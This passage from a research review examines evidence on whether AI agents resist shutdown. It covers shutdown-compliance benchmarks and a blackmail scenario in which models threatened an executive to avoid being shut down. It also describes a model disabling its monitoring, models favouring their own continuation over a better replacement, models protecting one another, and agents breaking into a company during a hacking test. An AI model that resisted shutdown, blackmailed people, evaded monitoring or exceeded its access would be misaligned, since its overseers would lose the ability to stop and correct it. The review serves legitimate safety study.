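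Rajamanoharan and Nanda attribute the resistance to ambiguous instructions rather than a survival drive, but pursuit of the task could also have contributed. The original instructions didn't settle whether finishing or stopping mattered more, and a model that gave more weight to finishing had a reason to resist. Clearer instructions changed those weights. An optimiser with two goals would behave this way, but so would a model that had simply learned in training to get past obstacles.

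One of the Palisade researchers has replied that the team never attributed the resistance to a general wish to survive, and agrees that much of it comes from something like a drive to complete tasks. The two sides still disagree about how easily instructions can remove it, since Palisade's own clarifications did not work in every model. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that Palisade saw more resistance when it told models they would never run again. This could be a sign of a wish to survive, but the models might also have resisted more because they concluded that they would never get another chance to finish their task.

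Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations. He doubts that this is much evidence about a future system whose continued operation would cause a catastrophe. The study used a single task in which resisting harmed nobody. Once the models were told to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4.

### Requests that a model can check

An agent told to stop in the middle of a job may not know whether the message came from its operator or an attacker. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) reduced this uncertainty by giving models a tool that checks whether a request carries the trusted operator's signature. It inserted shutdown requests into records of unfinished work and observed what each model did next. The records came from SWE-bench Verified (software-fixing tasks), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions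 with coding agents). The 63,000 tests covered seven models, 150 records, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each record.

Models failed to comply with an order to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. These rates are far below Palisade's 88–95%, but they don't show that newer models are safer, because here the order was explicit and the models could verify it. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench. Its last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers hid a false shutdown request in a file or query result that the model read, so stopping was an error.

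| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

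Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests to stop when they were unsigned and it couldn't check them, but none when they were signed. It obeyed only one of the 32 false requests. Caution about who is giving the orders explains this pattern better than a wish to stay on, since signed requests threaten the model's operation just as much as unsigned ones. Gemini obeyed most of the genuine requests but also most of the false ones.

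Doubt about whether a request is genuine doesn't explain every failure to comply. On SWE-chat, about 61% of the responses that didn't comply came after the tool had confirmed the signature. In one test on SWE-bench, Kimi checked a request, found it genuine and still asked for a delay because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. After being told in another request that it must stop because it had almost used up its token budget, Kimi wrote that it needed to apply the fix quickly before the budget ran out.

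Biyani and colleagues used another model to label the reasons given in responses that didn't comply. Between a quarter and a third of these responses, depending on the dataset, put the task first or said it was nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, 39% called the request suspicious. On SWE-bench, just over half gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues warn that the labels don't establish a model's underlying motivation.

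The wording of the requests provides some evidence that doesn't depend on models' self-reports. One request stated that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the model's changes, which left little reason to finish. In the tests with a signature check, models resisted this request least on all three datasets, as one would expect if they resist in order to complete the task. However, the six requests also differed in tone and urgency, and in the tests without the signature check, models resisted least when the request mentioned an emergency halt by a human overseer.

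These tests measure only whether a model obeys a request that has already arrived, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would pass. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. When other models judged how likely the transcripts were to be evaluations, the SWE-bench transcripts scored about 0.95 on average and the Terminal-Bench transcripts about 0.98. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts of real use.

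In the most serious recent case, the AI agents also seem to have been pursuing an assigned task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

### Blackmail and the pull of a story

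The blackmail test that Boudry compared to fiction comes from Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. As Chin describes it, they gave each of 16 models an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Instructing the models not to blackmail anyone made this less common but didn't eliminate it. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options and had not seen such behaviour in real use.

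In this scenario, shutdown would end both the model and its work, so the blackmail alone can't show which one the model was protecting. The email could also have prompted the model to continue a familiar kind of story. Claude blackmailed much more often when its written reasoning treated the situation as real than when it suspected a test, which seems to count against the story explanation. But a character in a story also believes the events are real, so a model playing that character might write the same thing.

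Later experiments support the story explanation more directly. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic used a related scenario in which an AI can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name shouldn't affect an optimiser calculating whether sabotage would help its goal, but it could easily affect a model that has learned how a character called Claude behaves and otherwise relies on the writing about AIs in its training data.

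Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes: safety training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, other training had generalised badly, or safety training had left a gap. They now favour the third. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. They think that when the model had to act through a company's email system, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

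To test this, researchers trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Misbehaviour fell substantially, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a larger version that added documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind also lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that reinforcement learning was not the main source of the problem.

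Training on good behaviour worked much better when the examples included reasons. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well as the best of the larger sets. The model had therefore learned something more general than a rule against particular acts.

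According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this evaluation. This may be partly because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like those in the evaluation. Kutasov and colleagues report that in very different situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaves far more often than some later Claude models. A score of zero therefore shows that developers can remove a behaviour they know about, but it is weaker evidence about behaviour they haven't tested.

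Small changes to the scenario also affect other companies' models. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in 65% of tests when the secret was an affair and 36% when it was bribery. Telling the model to act as a "principal" reduced the rate to 11% in the affair version, and telling it to act as a principal and mother reduced the rate to 8% in the bribery version. Shutdown is just as much of an obstacle to the assigned task when the model has a role, but the role may give the model another goal that outweighs the task, or a different character to imitate. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

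Knowing which explanation is right would help predict what models will do in other situations. A model that is imitating should act this way when a situation resembles something in its training text, while a model pursuing a goal should do so when the action would help achieve that goal. The results suggest that imitation plays a larger part in the blackmail scenario than in the maths test, where the timing of the shutdown made a large difference.

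### Changing what the training text says about AI

A more direct way to test imitation is to change the text a model learns from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model with the same architecture, varying what the text said about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added artificial documents, making up about 1% of the text, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

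They then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of invented situations, each with a good and a bad option. The bad option usually offered something useful for many goals, such as resources or avoiding shutdown. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before any later training. Only the first of the two question sets matched situations in the added documents.

| Text about AI | Matching situations | Other situations |
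|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The fall to 6% on the second set is strong evidence that the model learned something general about how AIs behave. The increase to 51% is much weaker evidence, because a model choosing at random would pick the bad option half the time, so the result doesn't show that the model had come to prefer it. The second set also showed no increase.

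All four models then received the same further training, intended to make them helpful and safe. On the matching questions, with a prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AIs. The model that had read more about badly behaved AIs now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. If so, removing every story about badly behaved AIs from the training data would not necessarily be the best policy.

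The experiment shows that descriptions of AI can affect these choices when the architecture stays the same, but not that they cause most resistance in advanced agents. The models were small and answered single questions rather than carrying out long tasks. They also had no reinforcement learning that rewards completing tasks, so they had little chance to learn the habits that may have mattered in the maths test.

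Researchers can also teach a model to argue for its own survival. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), the training examples described what would be lost in a shutdown, including accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. The researchers tested the trained models in 36 conversations about subjects such as shutdown and replacement, and another model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. A conversation that scored 8 contained clear arguments for continued operation, but no refusal or deception.

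The lost context and unfinished work in those examples are instrumental reasons of the kind Omohundro described, and the models had been trained to give them. So an agent that mentions an unfinished task may have learned that AIs say this when somebody threatens to turn them off, without working out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing. Changing the task and seeing whether the behaviour changes gives better evidence.

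### Protecting itself, its goals or another model

Some benchmarks ask a model to choose between benefiting people and benefiting itself. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) cite one by He and colleagues (2025). Migliarini's team suspects that models learn to deny wanting to survive, whatever they would actually do, so it looked for inconsistency instead.

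One test presents the same decision twice. For example, an installed system might score 80% on some benchmarks and a proposed replacement 81%. The researchers ask the model whether to replace the installed system, once telling it that it is the installed system and once that it is the replacement. A model could reasonably decide either way on whether one percentage point justifies the trouble of switching, but it should give the same answer both times. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of cases in which the model recommends keeping the installed system when told it is that system, but recommends switching when told it is the replacement.

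Of 23 models tested on 1,000 such decisions, 13 had rates above 40%. GPT-5.2 scored 61%, a version of Grok 4 that doesn't write out its reasoning scored 78%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5%. When biased models were the installed system, they often invented costs of switching, such as operational risk, but they dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement. The bias was strongest when the two systems' scores were close. A model answering at random would have a rate of 25%, but it would also vote against itself in both roles 25% of the time, and Migliarini and colleagues say the tested models did this extremely rarely.

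The bias is real, but "self-preservation" may be the wrong name for it. A model told that it is the replacement also recommends itself, even though nobody threatens to shut it down. A model that always favoured the system it had been told it was would score 100% without caring about survival.

The bias is also hard to explain as a means to good benchmark performance, because the better replacement would serve that goal. More reasoning made models less biased. The bias score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 70% with little reasoning to 38% with a lot, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 86% to 42% when it was allowed to reason. If the bias came from working out that survival is useful, more reasoning should probably have strengthened it. The bias looks more like loyalty to an assigned role, which models partly correct when they reason for longer.

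Evidence that models protect their goals has a similar weakness, because the goal usually comes from the prompt. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages suggesting it would soon be replaced. According to Chin, o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of tests, but in less than 1% without the strong wording. This shows that a model may act to protect a goal someone has just given it, but not that training had given o1 a lasting goal of its own.

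Fortune (2026) reports on experiments at the University of California in which models also acted to preserve one another, and did so more when they knew about other models in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from human writing, in which people protect relatives and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. An agent's interest in its own survival doesn't directly explain this behaviour, but keeping another model running could still help the agent with a task. A good test would therefore include a model that was of no use to the agent.

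### What reinforcement learning adds

The evidence is mixed on whether more reinforcement learning makes models resist shutdown more, as one might expect if it rewards them for completing tasks. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues (2023), which found that models more often expressed a preference for avoiding shutdown after more *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a method that rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. But models may not act on the preferences they state in a questionnaire.

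The two-role test gave the opposite result for a different kind of reinforcement learning. Migliarini and colleagues compared two models built from the Qwen3-30B base model. The version trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering had a self-preservation rate of 33%, compared with 77% for the ordinary version. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the reasoning version also wrote out its reasoning during the test.

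*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrates one way that RLHF could strengthen a tendency nobody intended to reward. In RLHF, graders compare a model's answers and pick the better one without recording why. If the model's best answers also contain some irrelevant feature, the reward can come to favour that feature too.

Researchers built a model so that its better answers tended to mention AI. After RLHF, its rate of mentioning AI rose from 19% to 100%, although the graders, mostly another language model, had no preference for the word. The increase didn't occur when the researchers removed the link between the word and answer quality. The coin experiments had the same ambiguity, since what was rewarded was also correlated with something else during training.

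Hahm and colleagues then built models whose better answers expressed a wish to stay in operation, acquire resources or improve their own reasoning. They tested these tendencies only under a simpler form of selection, in which a reward model picks the best of several answers. All three became more common as the number of answers increased. For example, if a fifth of a model's answers include a request for more resources, and these always score higher than the rest, the best of four answers will include such a request with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

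In this experiment, selection favours statements about survival or resources even though survival and resources themselves bring no benefit. The researchers deliberately linked those statements to quality, so the result doesn't show how often such a link arises in ordinary training. It does mean a model could come out of training with what looks like an instrumental goal even if pursuing that goal had never helped it complete a task.

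### What researchers have yet to test

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They judged the evidence for self-preservation to be "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has significant weaknesses. The label isn't an estimate of probability. They gave none of the studies a high rating for similarity to real use. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviour under realistic conditions.

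Most of the shutdown experiments also supply the goal in the prompt, so they can show that an agent resists shutdown for the sake of a task it has just received, but not whether it would do so for a goal it acquired in training. Biyani and colleagues propose using their method on models deliberately trained to have bad goals. Researchers could usefully give such a model one task that serves its hidden goal and another that doesn't, to see whether resistance depends on the assigned task or the learned goal.

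Researchers have studied efficiency and information much less. None of these experiments tests whether a model pursues either as a means to a goal, let alone values it for its own sake. Researchers could test this for efficiency by giving an agent a series of tasks and letting it carry unused tokens forward in only some runs. An agent that saves tokens only as a means to a goal should save more when it can use them later.

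A similar experiment could test whether agents preserve information. Researchers could give an agent two archives of equal size, one useful for its remaining work and the other useful only to people, and reduce its working budget for each archive it kept. An agent that valued information only as a means would keep the first archive and delete the second. Keeping both wouldn't prove that the agent valued information for its own sake, because developers train coding agents to be careful with users' files. The researchers would also have to tell some agents that the owners no longer wanted the second archive, and see whether those agents still gave up budget to keep it.
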